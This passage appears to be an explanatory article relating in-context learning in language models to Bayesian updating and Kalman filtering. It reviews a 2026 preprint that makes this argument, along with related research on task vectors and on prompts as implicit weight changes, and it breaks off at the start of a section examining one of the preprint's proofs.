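# In-context learning as sequential Bayesian estimation and Kalman filtering, and the limits of the comparison

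## In-context learning, Bayesian updating and the Kalman filter

In-context learning is a language model's improvement on a task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights, the numbers set during training. The Kalman filter, a method from control engineering, estimates a hidden quantity, such as a spacecraft's position, from a series of noisy measurements. After each measurement, it updates the estimate and the remaining uncertainty. *Filtering Beats Fine Tuning*, a 2026 preprint, proposes interpreting in-context learning as this kind of filtering, where the hidden state represents the task and the prompt provides noisy evidence about it.

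Comparing in-context learning to a filter can mean any of three claims, none of which implies the next. A filter's equations might describe how a model's answers change as examples accumulate. A transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, might be able to carry out a filter's arithmetic if someone chose its weights for that purpose. Or a model produced by ordinary training might actually carry out that arithmetic.

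### Learning a task from the prompt

Take a prompt of three lines:

```
house → maison
bread → pain
milk →
```

A capable model continues with "lait". Neither "French" nor "translate" appears in the prompt, so only the two finished lines indicate the task. A transformer continues the text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. For each token it runs a forward pass, a fixed sequence of calculations that produces a probability for every possible next token. At each layer, an operation called attention draws in information from earlier tokens, taking more from those that score as relevant. None of these steps changes the model's weights.

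Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, measured the effect in GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights. They compared zero-shot prompts, which contained only an instruction, with one-shot prompts, which added one example, and few-shot prompts, which added as many examples as would fit, typically 10 to 100. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, accuracy was 64.3% with zero-shot prompts, 68.0% with one-shot and 71.2% with few-shot. They also trained seven smaller models, and the gap between the conditions often widened with model size. Some tasks stayed hard in all three conditions, including ANLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another.

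In symbols, with $u$ for an input and $y$ for the right output, *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning* (2024) defines the procedure as sampling an answer from

$$\hat{y}_{k+1} \sim \text{LM}(\,\cdot \mid u_1, y_1, \dots, u_k, y_k, u_{k+1}).$$

This specifies the input and the output, but not how the model gets from one to the other. Brown and colleagues chose their terms to avoid prejudging whether GPT-3 learns a task from scratch from the prompt or recognises one from its training. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) lists Bayesian inference, gradient descent, linear regression and meta-learning among the interpretations researchers have tried since. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training* cites evidence that in-context learning does not always resemble a standard learning algorithm.

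The Kalman filter belongs to the Bayesian family on that list. In one important special case it is also linear regression, which is one reason the comparison is hard to test.

### Bayes' rule, one observation at a time

Bayes' rule turns a prior distribution, the probabilities of the possible values of an unknown before some data arrive, into a posterior distribution, their probabilities afterwards. Let $x$ be the unknown and $y_1, y_2, \dots$ the observations, and write $y_{1:k}$ for the first $k$ of them. Suppose that once $x$ is known, each observation is independent of the others. Then the rule works as a sequential update:

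$$p(x \mid y_{1:k}) = \frac{1}{Z_k}\; p(y_k \mid x)\; p(x \mid y_{1:k-1}).$$

The last factor is the previous step's posterior, which now serves as the prior. The likelihood $p(y_k \mid x)$ is the probability of the new observation given each candidate value of $x$, and the constant $Z_k$ makes the result sum to one.

For example, a bent coin might land heads with probability 0.9 or 0.3, with both values equally likely at the start. One head raises the probability that the 0.9 value is correct from 0.5 to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.15) = 0.75. With 0.75 as the new prior, a second head raises it to 0.90. Applying Bayes' rule to both heads at once gives the same result, 0.405/(0.405 + 0.045) = 0.90. As Särkkä and Svensson (2023) point out in *Bayesian Filtering and Smoothing*, the recursion always ends at exactly the posterior that a single calculation on the whole data set would give, and reordering the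 observations does not change it.

The unknown may also move between observations, as a spacecraft does. The recursion then needs an extra step, which carries the old posterior forward through a model of the movement before the next observation comes in:

$$p(x_k \mid y_{1:k-1}) = \int p(x_k \mid x_{k-1})\, p(x_{k-1} \mid y_{1:k-1})\, dx_{k-1}.$$

For most models this integral has no exact solution. If the state has finitely many possible values, the integral becomes a sum, and the result is the standard recursion for a hidden Markov model, long used in speech recognition. If the movement and the measurements are both linear and all the noise is Gaussian, every distribution in the recursion stays Gaussian. A mean and a covariance then describe each distribution completely, and the procedure reduces to a few lines of matrix algebra.

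### The Kalman filter

Those few lines are the Kalman filter, which Rudolf Kalman published in 1960. It starts from a state-space model, a pair of equations for how a hidden state moves and how noisy observations depend on it:

$$x_k = A\,x_{k-1} + q_{k-1}, \qquad q_{k-1} \sim N(0, Q),$$

$$y_k = H_k\,x_k + r_k, \qquad r_k \sim N(0, R).$$

Here $x_k$ is the hidden state at step $k$, a list of one or more numbers, and $y_k$ is the observation. The matrix $A$ maps the state from one step to the next, and $H_k$ determines which combination of the state's components the observation reflects. The process noise $q$ is random movement of the state, with covariance $Q$, and the observation noise $r$ is random error in the measurement, with covariance $R$. $N(m, P)$ denotes a Gaussian distribution with mean $m$ and covariance $P$, and the recursion starts from a prior $N(m_0, P_0)$ for the state.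 Särkkä and Svensson warn readers used to regression that $x$ is now the unknown, not the input; any inputs are part of $H_k$.

In the example of a car moving in two dimensions, the state has four components, two for position and two for velocity. The matrix $A$ adds velocity times elapsed time to position, and the matrix $H$ picks out the position, so the sensor does not measure velocity directly. On simulated data, the raw measurements had a typical position error of 0.77, and the filter reduced it to 0.43.

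The filter alternates between two steps. The predict step moves the estimate and its uncertainty forward in time:

$$m_k^- = A\,m_{k-1}, \qquad P_k^- = A\,P_{k-1}A^{\mathsf T} + Q.$$

The superscript minus marks a value from before the new observation, and $\mathsf T$ marks a transposed matrix. The update step brings in the observation:

$$v_k = y_k - H_k m_k^-$$

$$S_k = H_k P_k^- H_k^{\mathsf T} + R$$

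$$K_k = P_k^- H_k^{\mathsf T} S_k^{-1}$$

$$m_k = m_k^- + K_k v_k$$

$$P_k = P_k^- - K_k S_k K_k^{\mathsf T}$$

The innovation $v_k$ is the difference between the observation and the filter's prediction of it, and $S_k$ is the variance of the innovation under the model. The Kalman gain $K_k$ is the weight given to the innovation to correct the estimate. The posterior mean $m_k$ is the new estimate, and the posterior covariance $P_k$ is the remaining uncertainty about the state given the data so far.

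When the state is a single number and $H = 1$, the gain is $P^-/(P^- + R)$. It is near 1 when the prior uncertainty is much larger than the measurement noise, so the estimate moves most of the way to the new reading, and near 0 when the reading is much noisier than the prior estimate.

The covariance update has an equivalent form that is easier to reason with. The inverse of a covariance is a precision, and in terms of precisions the update is an addition:

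$$P_k^{-1} = (P_k^-)^{-1} + H_k^{\mathsf T} R^{-1} H_k.$$

Each observation adds $H^{\mathsf T}R^{-1}H$ to the precision. In the scalar case with $H = 1$, $P = P^-R/(P^- + R)$, so $1/P = 1/P^- + 1/R$. The mean satisfies $P_k^{-1}m_k = (P_k^-)^{-1}m_k^- + H_k^{\mathsf T}R^{-1}y_k$, so the new estimate is an average of the old estimate and the data, weighted by their precisions.

Kalman's own derivation used geometric projections and did not need the Gaussian assumption. Without Gaussian noise, the filter is still the best estimator among those that combine the observations linearly. However, $m_k$ and $P_k$ are no longer guaranteed to describe the whole posterior distribution, and a nonlinear method may do better.

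### Three readings of a fixed quantity

Suppose a quantity stays constant, so that $A = 1$ and $Q = 0$. The prior has mean 0 and variance 4, the measurement noise has variance $R = 1$, and $H = 1$. The three readings are 2, 3 and 1, in that order.

| Step | Reading | Innovation | Gain | Mean | Variance | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | – | 0 | 4.00 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 2 | 2.00 | 0.80 | 1.60 | 0.80 | 1.25 |
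| 2 | 3 | 1.40 | 0.44 | 2.22 | 0.44 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 1 | −1.22 | 0.31 | 1.85 | 0.31 | 3.25 |

Each reading adds $1/R = 1$ to the precision. The gain falls as the estimate becomes more certain, so the third reading differs from its prediction by 1.22 but moves the estimate by only 0.38. A batch calculation divides the sum of all the readings by the final precision, 6/3.25, and gives the same estimate of 1.85.

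If the readings arrive in the order 1, 2, 3, the means after each update are 0.80, 1.33 and 1.85. This sequence differs from the previous one, but the final mean is the same. Order doesn't affect the final mean when the state is static ($A = I$, the identity matrix, and $Q = 0$), because the predict step changes nothing and each observation adds its own term to a running sum.

The same recursion has another name in statistics. Särkkä and Svensson fit a straight line $y_k = \theta_1 + \theta_2 t_k + \varepsilon_k$ one point at a time by treating the two coefficients as the hidden state and setting $H_k = (1 \;\; t_k)$. This is recursive least squares, and its equations are the Kalman update with the predict step left out. Its end point is ridge regression, the method that picks the coefficients $x$ that minimise

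$$\sum_i (y_i - H_i x)^2 + \lambda \lVert x \rVert^2,$$

so that a penalty of size $\lambda$ pulls them towards zero. Akram and Vikalo (2024), in *Transformers as Implicit State Estimators*, state the condition for the two to coincide. If the prior is Gaussian with mean zero and variance $\tau^2$ in every direction, and the noise is Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$, then ridge regression with $\lambda = \sigma^2/\tau^2$ gives the posterior mean. In the example $\lambda$ is 1/4 and the ridge formula reads 6/(3 + 0.25). Ordinary least squares, which has no penalty, gives the plain average of 2. The prior counts for a quarter of a reading at zero.

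Because of this equality, if a model's predictions on a fixed linear task match those of a Kalman filter, they match those of ridge regression equally well. To distinguish the two, an experimenter has to make the hidden state change over time, or look inside the network for quantities that a running filter would need but a one-off regression would not.

Order-independence also has a counterpart in the data, which are called exchangeable when their joint probability is the same in every order. The readings of the fixed quantity are exchangeable because each has variance 5 before any data arrive (4 from the prior and 1 from the noise) and every pair has covariance 4. They are far from independent, since a high first reading makes a high second one more likely, and without that dependence nobody could learn anything from them. Exchangeability also implies the martingale property for forecasts,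 which means that, given the same data, the forecast for the next item equals the forecast for any later item.

### What the covariance depends on

None of the equations for $P_k^-$, $S_k$, $K_k$ and $P_k$ contains $y_k$. In the linear-Gaussian case, the covariance therefore does not depend on the observed values, and an engineer can compute the whole sequence of variances and gains before the first measurement. The covariance does depend on $H_k$, so in a regression the uncertainty depends on the choice of inputs but not on the outcomes.

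This can look odd with bad data. If the third reading had been 100 instead of 1, the innovation would be about 98, or about 81 times its predicted standard deviation. The mean would jump to 32.3, but the variance would still be 0.31. A person who saw such a reading would doubt the instrument or the model, but the filter has no variable for that doubt. Its covariance measures uncertainty assuming the model is right, so a small $P$ does not by itself show that the estimate is accurate.

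The covariance also need not shrink to nothing. Let the quantity take a random step between readings, with $A = 1$ and $Q = 1$, and keep $R = 1$. Each predict step now adds 1 to the variance before each update reduces it, so

$$P_k = \frac{P_{k-1} + 1}{P_{k-1} + 2}.$$

From a prior variance of 4, the sequence runs 0.833, 0.647, 0.622, 0.619 and then barely changes. At the fixed point $P = (P + 1)/(P + 2)$, so $P^2 + P - 1 = 0$ and $P = (\sqrt5 - 1)/2 \approx 0.618$. This is the reciprocal of the golden ratio, and *Lainiotis filter, golden section and Fibonacci sequence* derives the same connection for a related filter on a random walk. If the filter starts from perfect knowledge, with variance 0, its uncertainty grows as readings come in, and the variance rises through 0.500, 0.600 and 0.615 towards the same value.

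*Steady-State Kalman Filter and the DARE*, course notes from TU Berlin, gives the general result. The DARE is the discrete algebraic Riccati equation, the matrix version of the quadratic above. If the model's matrices are constant and meet mild conditions, the covariance converges to the same value from any starting point, and the gain settles to a constant.

For a quantity that drifts as a random walk, the algebra gives a floor of

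$$P = \tfrac12\left(-Q + \sqrt{Q^2 + 4QR}\right),$$

and even slow drift has a price. With $R = 1$ and $Q = 0.01$, which means steps with a tenth of the standard deviation of the measurement noise, the variance stops falling at about 0.095. A filter for a truly fixed quantity reaches that level after some ten readings and continues downwards. A filter that allows for the drift stays there after ten thousand.

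With a constant gain, a reading's weight shrinks as newer readings arrive. In the steady state with $Q = R = 1$, each new estimate is 0.618 times the latest reading plus 0.382 times the previous estimate, so the latest three readings have weights of 0.618, 0.236 and 0.090, from newest to oldest. Order now matters because the state drifts and the latest reading is the most informative about its current value. From the same prior as before, the readings 2, 3, 1 give a final mean of 1.58, while 1, 2, 3 give 2.47. The readings are also no longer exchangeable, since before any data arrive the first has variance 6, the second 7 and the third 8.

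### Curved models: the extended Kalman filter

Few real systems are linear. If the state moves by a curved function $f$ and the observations depend on it through another curved function $h$, the model becomes

$$x_k = f(x_{k-1}) + q_{k-1}, \qquad y_k = h(x_k) + r_k,$$

and the exact posterior is in general no longer Gaussian. The extended Kalman filter applies the Kalman recursion anyway, after linearisation, which means replacing a curved function by its tangent at a chosen point. The slopes of $f$ at the last estimate take the place of $A$, and the slopes of $h$ at the predicted state take the place of $H$. The predicted state and the innovation still use the curved functions themselves, so that $v_k = y_k - h(m_k^-)$.

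One of Särkkä and Svensson's examples is a pendulum whose sensor measures the sine of its angle. The slope of the sine is the cosine, so a reading adds $\cos^2(\text{angle})/R$ to the precision in the direction of the angle. This is $1/R$ at an estimated angle of zero, a quarter of that at 60 degrees, and zero at 90 degrees, where the tangent is flat. The covariance therefore depends on the estimated angle, and through it on the readings, whereas in the linear case it was independent of the data. The method still worked well in their simulation, with a typical error of 0.17 in the angle, compared with a standard deviation of 0.32 in the measurement noise.

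Särkkä and Svensson write that the filter "will not work in problems with considerable non-linearities" because its approximation is local. They add that it requires differentiable functions and Gaussian noise, and that the noise requirement rules out models with discrete-valued random variables. Text consists of discrete tokens, so any application to language models has to deal with that restriction.

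### Observability and epistemic uncertainty

Plenty of data can still leave part of a state unknown. Take a fixed state with two components, $a$ and $b$, each with prior variance 4, and an instrument that measures only their sum, with noise variance 1. Here $H = (1 \;\; 1)$, and every reading adds the same matrix to the precision:

$$H^{\mathsf T}R^{-1}H = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

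After a thousand readings of the sum, the variance along the direction in which $a$ and $b$ rise together has fallen from 4 to 0.0005. The variance along the direction in which one rises and the other falls by the same amount is still 4. More readings of the sum will not reduce it, but a single reading of $a$ alone would.

Observability rules out such cases. It requires the observations together to determine every direction of the hidden state, though no single observation has to. The car's sensor measures only position, but two positions a known time apart give a velocity, so the full state is observable. A fixed state is observable exactly when the sum of the terms $H_k^{\mathsf T}R^{-1}H_k$ has an inverse. In a regression with two coefficients, the sum has no inverse if every example has the same input, however many examples there are.

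TU Berlin's convergence result assumes a weaker condition, detectability, which requires only that every part of the state that does not decay on its own affect the observations. Without detectability, according to the notes, the gain can settle to a constant, as it would in a working filter, while the true error grows without limit.

Even full knowledge of the state would not make the next reading predictable, because measurement noise remains. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty that more data could remove, as opposed to noise in the outcomes themselves. The Kalman equations keep the two apart in the variance of the next observation,

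$$S_k = H_k P_k^- H_k^{\mathsf T} + R,$$

where, for a fixed state, the first term is epistemic and the second is noise. After the three readings of 2, 3 and 1 the predictive variance for a fourth is 0.31 + 1 = 1.31. After a hundred readings it would be 1.01, and it can never fall below 1. Anyone who sees only the spread of the forecasts, and does not know $R$, cannot recover the split. A spread of 1.31 fits a well-measured quantity and a noisy instrument, with 0.31 and 1, just as it fits a poorly measured quantity and a better instrument, with 0.81 and 0.5.

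## The proposal: in-context learning as estimation of a hidden task state

*Filtering Beats Fine Tuning* treats each token of the prompt as one measurement of the task, and the posterior covariance as the remaining uncertainty about it. Andrew Kiruluta of UC Berkeley's School of Information posted the paper in January 2026 and calls it "theory-first". Its central claim is that the shrinking of this covariance, which Kiruluta calls "covariance collapse", drives in-context learning.

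### Building the state-space model

Write all of a model's weights as one long list $\theta_0$ of $D$ numbers. Kiruluta proposes that after token $t$ of a prompt the model behaves as if its weights were

$$\theta_t = \theta_0 + B\,x_t.$$

Here $x_t$ is the latent task state, a list of $d$ numbers, with $d$ far smaller than $D$. Each of the $d$ columns of the matrix $B$ is a direction in which all the weights can shift together, and $x_t$ sets the distance along each direction. The stored weights remain $\theta_0$. This resembles fine-tuning methods such as LoRA, which train a small low-rank addition to a frozen model, but Kiruluta's account uses a filter to estimate $x_t$ from the prompt instead of training it.

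Keeping $d$ small also keeps the covariance manageable. The covariance of a ten-number state has 100 entries, whereas a covariance over 7 billion weights would have about $5 \times 10^{19}$.

The state follows the standard filter's linear rule, $x_t = A\,x_{t-1} + q_{t-1}$. The matrix $A$ describes how much the task persists from one token to the next, and $Q$, the covariance of the process noise $q_{t-1}$, allows for changes of task and errors in the model. A prompt with a single task would suit $A = I$ and a $Q$ near zero, while a conversation that changes subject would need a larger $Q$.

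The measurement is less obvious, because tokens are discrete and the Kalman filter assumes Gaussian noise. Kiruluta gets round this by measuring a real number, the token's negative log-likelihood:

$$\ell_t(\theta) = -\log p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}),$$

where $y_t$ is the token and $y_{<t}$ are the tokens before it. This is the model's loss on the token. It is 0.69 for a token with probability one half and 4.61 for a token with probability one in a hundred.

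The loss is a curved function of the weights, so the next step is linearisation about $\theta_0$:

$$\ell_t(\theta_t) \approx \ell_t(\theta_0) + \nabla_\theta \ell_t^{\mathsf T} B\,x_t + r_t.$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta \ell_t$ lists the slope of the loss with respect to each weight. The term $r_t$ absorbs whatever the straight line misses, together with randomness in the text, and the theory treats it as Gaussian with variance $R_t$. Subtracting the loss at $\theta_0$ from both sides leaves an ordinary linear measurement,

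$$z_t = H_t x_t + r_t, \qquad H_t = \nabla_\theta \ell_t^{\mathsf T} B,$$

where $z_t$ is the difference between the loss at $\theta_t$ and the loss at $\theta_0$. $H_t$ is a row of $d$ numbers, one for the slope of the loss along each column of $B$. The Kalman update then applies as usual, with $z_t$ as the observation, and each token adds $H_t^{\mathsf T} R_t^{-1} H_t$ to the precision.

As an invented example, suppose the state has two components, which shift the model towards translating into French and towards a formal style. Both start with mean 0 and variance 1, and $R = 1$. For the token "maison" after "house →", let $H = (-3 \;\; 0)$, so that a unit step towards French lowers the loss by 3 and formality has no effect. If the measured change in loss is −3, the gain on the French component is −0.3 and its estimate moves from 0 to 0.9. Its variance falls from 1 to 0.1, while that of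 the formality component stays at 1. The arrow after "bread" is easy to predict whatever the task. With $H = (-0.1 \;\; 0)$, it would raise the precision (inverse variance) of the French component only from 10 to 10.01.

The example assumes that the measured change of −3 is available. A frozen model in ordinary use computes only the loss at $\theta_0$, and Kiruluta does not explain where the loss at $\theta_t$ would come from. The preprint's general algorithm avoids this problem because it assumes labelled data. Its innovation is the difference between the right answer and the adapted model's output, and $H_t$ contains the slopes of that output with respect to the state.

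The straight-line approximation is accurate only near $\theta_0$, so Kiruluta also describes an extended Kalman filter, which recomputes $H_t$ at the current estimate. For large models, Kiruluta suggests approximations of the covariance that need less computation, such as a diagonal matrix or a set of sampled states, but leaves analyzing their errors to future work.

### How much a token reveals

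Kiruluta connects the precision update to Fisher information, a standard measure of how strongly the probabilities of the data respond to a small change in the parameters. For the next token it is the matrix

$$F_t = \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta \ell_t\, \nabla_\theta \ell_t^{\mathsf T}\right],$$

where the average runs over the tokens that the model itself might produce. Since $H_t^{\mathsf T}H_t = B^{\mathsf T}\nabla_\theta \ell_t \nabla_\theta \ell_t^{\mathsf T} B$, its average is $B^{\mathsf T}F_tB$, the part of the Fisher information that lies along the columns of $B$. As it reads the prompt, the filter adds up this information, with each token's share divided by its noise variance.

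Each token supplies a single number, so it adds precision along only one direction of the state. The measurements therefore can't determine all of a ten-component state until there are at least ten tokens, including ten with linearly independent rows $H_t$. The size of $d$ therefore matters for any claim about learning from a few examples.

### What the account is meant to explain

The proposal must first explain why in-context learning is fast. When a filter starts with a broad prior, its first few informative measurements greatly improve its estimate, because they add to a precision that was close to zero. On Kiruluta's account, a language model needs only a few examples for the same reason.

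In gradient-based training, engineers usually reduce the step size on a schedule. A filter for a fixed state doesn't need one, because its gain falls as its uncertainty falls, as it did over the three readings in the previous section. Kiruluta calls this "automatic annealing" and argues that it prevents overfitting to very short prompts.

The account also treats a prompt as an experiment in which each token is a measurement of the task state. The prompt's value depends on the sum of the information from its tokens, which control engineers call the observability Gramian. For a fixed state this is the sum of the terms $H_t^{\mathsf T}R_t^{-1}H_t$. Its rank is the number of directions of the state about which the prompt provides information, and its conditioning reflects how evenly that information is spread across them. For example, the pairs "house → maison" and "bread → pain" fit the task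 of translating English into French equally as well as a task that translates single nouns and copies everything else. A translated sentence would distinguish the two tasks, but a third noun would not. The theory would therefore explain why some demonstrations help much more than others, and it suggests choosing examples that provide information about the directions that are still uncertain.

The most distinctive prediction, stated in the abstract, is that covariance contraction "typically precedes" convergence of the posterior mean. In the three-reading example, the first reading removed 80% of the variance, but the estimate was still changing at the third. Kiruluta argues that this early drop in uncertainty is why language models generalise reliably after a few informative tokens, before the estimate has settled.

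Kiruluta presents this treatment of uncertainty as the main difference from earlier theories, and reads earlier Bayesian accounts as mostly about what a transformer can represent, with little on how its uncertainty changes. Meta-learning methods such as MAML, which learns initial weights that a few gradient steps can adapt to a new task, do not track a covariance. Neural tangent kernel theory also approximates a network by a function linear in its weights, but it is a theory of training and yields a single prediction without a posterior.

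### The four theorems

The first three theorems assume that the matrices are bounded and that the state is uniformly observable. Uniform observability means that, for some window length $T$ and some $\alpha > 0$, any $T$ consecutive tokens supply at least $\alpha$ of information about every direction of the state. For a language model, the prompt must keep providing information about every aspect of the task.

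Under these assumptions, the first theorem states that the covariance stays below a finite ceiling that does not depend on its starting value. The second states that the covariance shrinks exponentially, with each further window of $T$ tokens multiplying the bound on it by the same factor below one. This is much faster than for the fixed quantity in the previous section, where the variance fell roughly as one over the number of readings.

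The third theorem bounds the estimate's mean squared error by the sum of the variances in $P_t$ plus a term proportional to the size of the process noise. The fourth concerns the limit in which the measurement noise goes to zero while the covariance is held constant. The mean update then becomes a gradient descent step, with the constant covariance as the step size. Kiruluta concludes that gradient descent is a degenerate form of filtering that discards uncertainty.

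An appendix adds classical results for linear regression. If the regression coefficients are fixed and the inputs keep supplying information, the covariance goes to zero and the estimate converges to the true value. The total squared prediction error then grows only as the logarithm of the number of observations. With process noise, the covariance settles at a steady level, as in the previous section's drifting example.

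Kiruluta sketches proofs of the four theorems, relying largely on filtering textbooks. The theorems concern the assumed state-space model. They apply to a language model only to the extent that its prompts and gradients meet the assumptions, and Kiruluta does not check this for any model.

### The experiments

The preprint's first experiment uses synthetic linear regression. The task is a hidden list of coefficients, and each observation combines them with random Gaussian inputs and adds noise. Kiruluta starts a Kalman filter from a broad prior and compares it with stochastic gradient descent at a fixed step size. He reports that the filter's uncertainty shrinks within a few samples, its mean converges more slowly, and gradient descent is slower and less stable than the filter. The experiment doesn't involve a language model, and the simulated data satisfy the filter's assumptions exactly.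 The drop in uncertainty therefore follows from the filter's equations and isn't evidence that language models behave like filters.

The second experiment does use a frozen transformer. Kiruluta shifts its token scores along a known low-dimensional direction and runs an extended Kalman filter to recover the shift from the token losses. Kiruluta reports rapid contraction after a few demonstration tokens, followed by stable predictions. However, the filter is an outside addition to the transformer, so its success would show that such a filter can adapt a model, but not whether the transformer's own in-context learning works similarly.

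The paper reports no numerical results for either experiment. It does not name the transformer or give the state dimension, noise level or number of samples, and its only figure is a diagram of the method. Kiruluta calls the experiments "sanity checks" and writes that the theory does not depend on them. Neither experiment fine-tunes a language model, so the paper does not directly test the comparison in its title.

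The appendix describes two more tests. One compares Kalman adaptation with gradient descent and ridge regression on features from a fixed random network. Under the heading "Expected outcome", Kiruluta writes that the Kalman method converges in 5 to 10 samples and outperforms gradient descent. Kiruluta does not claim that it beats ridge regression, which would give the same estimates with a matching penalty. In the other test, the true coefficients change halfway through the data. The filter reportedly tracks the change smoothly, but the appendix again gives no figures.

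No independent test of the preprint seems to have appeared. Kiruluta followed it in March 2026 with *From Gradients to Riccati Geometry*, a related proposal for engineers. It treats a network's weights as a hidden state and replaces backpropagation, the usual way of computing gradients, with Kalman updates. It also proposes using innovations to correct a transformer's internal activations. If this worked well, it would be a useful training method, but it would not show that ordinary transformers already filter their prompts.

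### What kind of claim is left

Kiruluta writes that the theory "does not assume that the transformer internally implements Bayesian updates" and describes it as a probabilistic model of adaptation. This leaves the first of the three claims one can make with the comparison, that a filter's equations describe how a model's behaviour changes as the prompt grows. Such a description can be accurate and useful without matching the internal process, just as a parabola describes the path of a thrown stone although the stone solves no equation.

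Parts of the preprint go further than this. The abstract calls Bayesian filtering a "foundational mechanism" for learning at inference time, and the preprint makes the causal claim that covariance contraction drives this learning. If the transformer holds nothing that corresponds to the covariance, it is hard to see what would be contracting.

The descriptive claim also needs more detail before anyone can test it. The predictions depend on $B$, $A$, $Q$, $R$ and the prior, and Kiruluta gives no procedure for finding them in an existing model. Anyone who chose all of these values after seeing the results could fit a wide range of learning curves, so a fair test would fix the values on one set of prompts and then predict the model's behaviour on another. The covariance also can't be read directly from the model's outputs, where it is mixed with noise.

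### Task vectors

The assumption with the best independent support is that a transformer reduces a prompt's examples to a compact representation of the task. The early evidence came from experiments on hidden states, the lists of numbers that the transformer computes at each token position after each layer.

In *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023) gave models prompts such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Plum →". They copied the hidden state at the last arrow from a middle layer and inserted it at the same layer while the model processed a new prompt with no examples, such as "Corn →". If that vector encodes the task, the model should answer "Yellow". Across 18 simple tasks and seven models with 2.8 to 30 billion weights, this procedure kept about 80–90% of ordinary in-context learning accuracy. Without the vector, the models reached only 10–20% of that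 accuracy.

The inserted vector could also override examples in the prompt. When the examples showed the task of giving the next letter of the alphabet and the vector came from an upper-case task, the model performed the upper-case task with 77% accuracy. Vectors from different examples of the same task were also close together, as expected if they estimate the same task state. Hendel and colleagues note that they tested only simple tasks with one-token answers and do not explain how the model forms or uses the vector.

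Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, traced the task information to particular attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between token positions. They shuffled the answers in a prompt so that its examples no longer showed a consistent task. They then replaced one head's output with its average from intact prompts and measured how far the probability of the right answer recovered. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, they took the ten heads with the largest effect, out of 448, and added their average outputs together into one vector. Adding this vector to prompts without examples raised accuracy on six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5%. In the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 2, a vector from 100 heads raised accuracy from 8.2% to 83.8%. These figures cover only questions that the model answered correctly when given ten examples.

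Both experiments intervene on the model, so they provide causal evidence that a single vector can carry much of the information about a simple task. The vector may correspond to the filter's mean, but neither experiment tests whether the model also represents uncertainty, so the results include no counterpart to the filter's covariance.

A single vector also has limits. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* that an inserted vector acts like one demonstration formed by blending all the examples. In the simplified transformers they analyse, one demonstration yields a rank-one matrix, which sends every input to a multiple of the same vector. Such a matrix $W$ cannot in general map $x$ to $y$ and also $y$ back to $x$. Both $x$ and $y$ would have to be multiples of that vector, so $y = cx$, and applying $W$ again gives $c^2 = 1$. The matrix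 can therefore map in both directions only by copying ($y = x$) or negation ($y = -x$).

They tested the prediction on Llama-7B with tasks that run in both directions, such as "a → A, B → b". With ten examples in the prompt, the model was right every time, but with the task vector its accuracy was 55%, close to guessing. The vector did much better on copying and antonyms, which behave roughly like the two exceptions. This result shows that one vector at one position can miss part of what the model learned from the prompt. It does not refute Kiruluta's proposal, because the hidden state could have more than one component.

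*Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (Yan, Yang and Zhong, 2026) comes closer to measuring a degree of belief. Yan, Yang and Zhong trained small transformers on sequences from a known set of tasks, including rolls of dice with different biases. Apart from a component for the current token, each hidden state was close to a weighted average of the vectors for the training tasks. The weights approximated the Bayesian posterior probabilities of those tasks and concentrated on the correct task as the sequence grew. For tasks outside the training set, the models used a nearly separate set of directions, which appeared only when training had covered enough different tasks.

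Yan and colleagues also report that the corresponding weights in an instruction-tuned language model track accumulating evidence about a persona much as a posterior would. This supports the idea that the model gradually updates a task state. Here the posterior covers a finite list of known tasks, whereas Kiruluta's Kalman filter has a Gaussian over a continuous range.

### The prompt as a change of weights

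Kiruluta's equation $\theta_t = \theta_0 + Bx_t$ treats the effect of a prompt as a change of weights. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, prove an exact result of this kind for a transformer block, which consists of an attention layer followed by a small feedforward network. Let $a$ be the attention layer's output for a query token without the context, and $a_C$ its output with the context. Let $W$ be the first weight matrix of the feedforward network. In the simplest case, removing the context and changing $W$ by

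$$\Delta W = \frac{W(a_C - a)\,a^{\mathsf T}}{\lVert a \rVert^2}$$

leaves the block's output exactly as it was. Since $a^{\mathsf T}a = \lVert a \rVert^2$, the modified matrix gives $(W + \Delta W)a = Wa + W(a_C - a) = Wa_C$. The change has rank one, because it is the product of one column and one row.

Other papers have extended the result to more realistic models. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) covers every token position and later blocks. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues, 2025) covers the designs of current models such as Gemma and Llama. In the second paper's tests on Gemma 3, a version with modified weights and no prompt produced nearly the same probabilities as the original model with the prompt.

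This gives Kiruluta's starting point a precise meaning, but only limited support. The identity holds for any context and any weights, even in an untrained network. Dherin and colleagues stress that the model never computes the weight change, and Goldwaser and colleagues add that infinitely many weight changes would produce the same output.

The change also depends on the query, through $a$. A task state should be nearly the same whichever question comes next, but the exact formula gives a different matrix for every token, and Goldwaser and colleagues had to recompute it at each step. A fixed $B$ also requires the changes for all queries to lie in one small subspace, which is not guaranteed by each change having rank one.

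Dherin and colleagues partly address this with an approximation. In a one-layer transformer trained on linear regression, they took one context and fitted a single weight change to the exact changes for up to 100 queries. As they used more queries, the fitted change worked better on queries left out of the fit. This is closer to what Kiruluta needs, although the evidence comes from a small model on a linear task.

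They also measured how much the exact change moved with each additional example. With attention layers, the movement shrank smoothly towards zero, but it remained unstable when a recurrent network replaced them. This shrinking resembles a falling Kalman gain, but any method that averages its examples also gives each new one less weight as the total grows.

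## Whether the mathematics shows that uncertainty contracts

The claim that a prompt shrinks uncertainty exponentially rests on Theorem 2 of *Filtering Beats Fine Tuning*, whose proof has two steps. The first step notes that every window of $T$ tokens raises the precision, the inverse of the covariance, by at least a fixed amount $\alpha$ in every direction:

$$P_{t+T}^{-1} \succeq P_t^{-1} + \alpha I.$$

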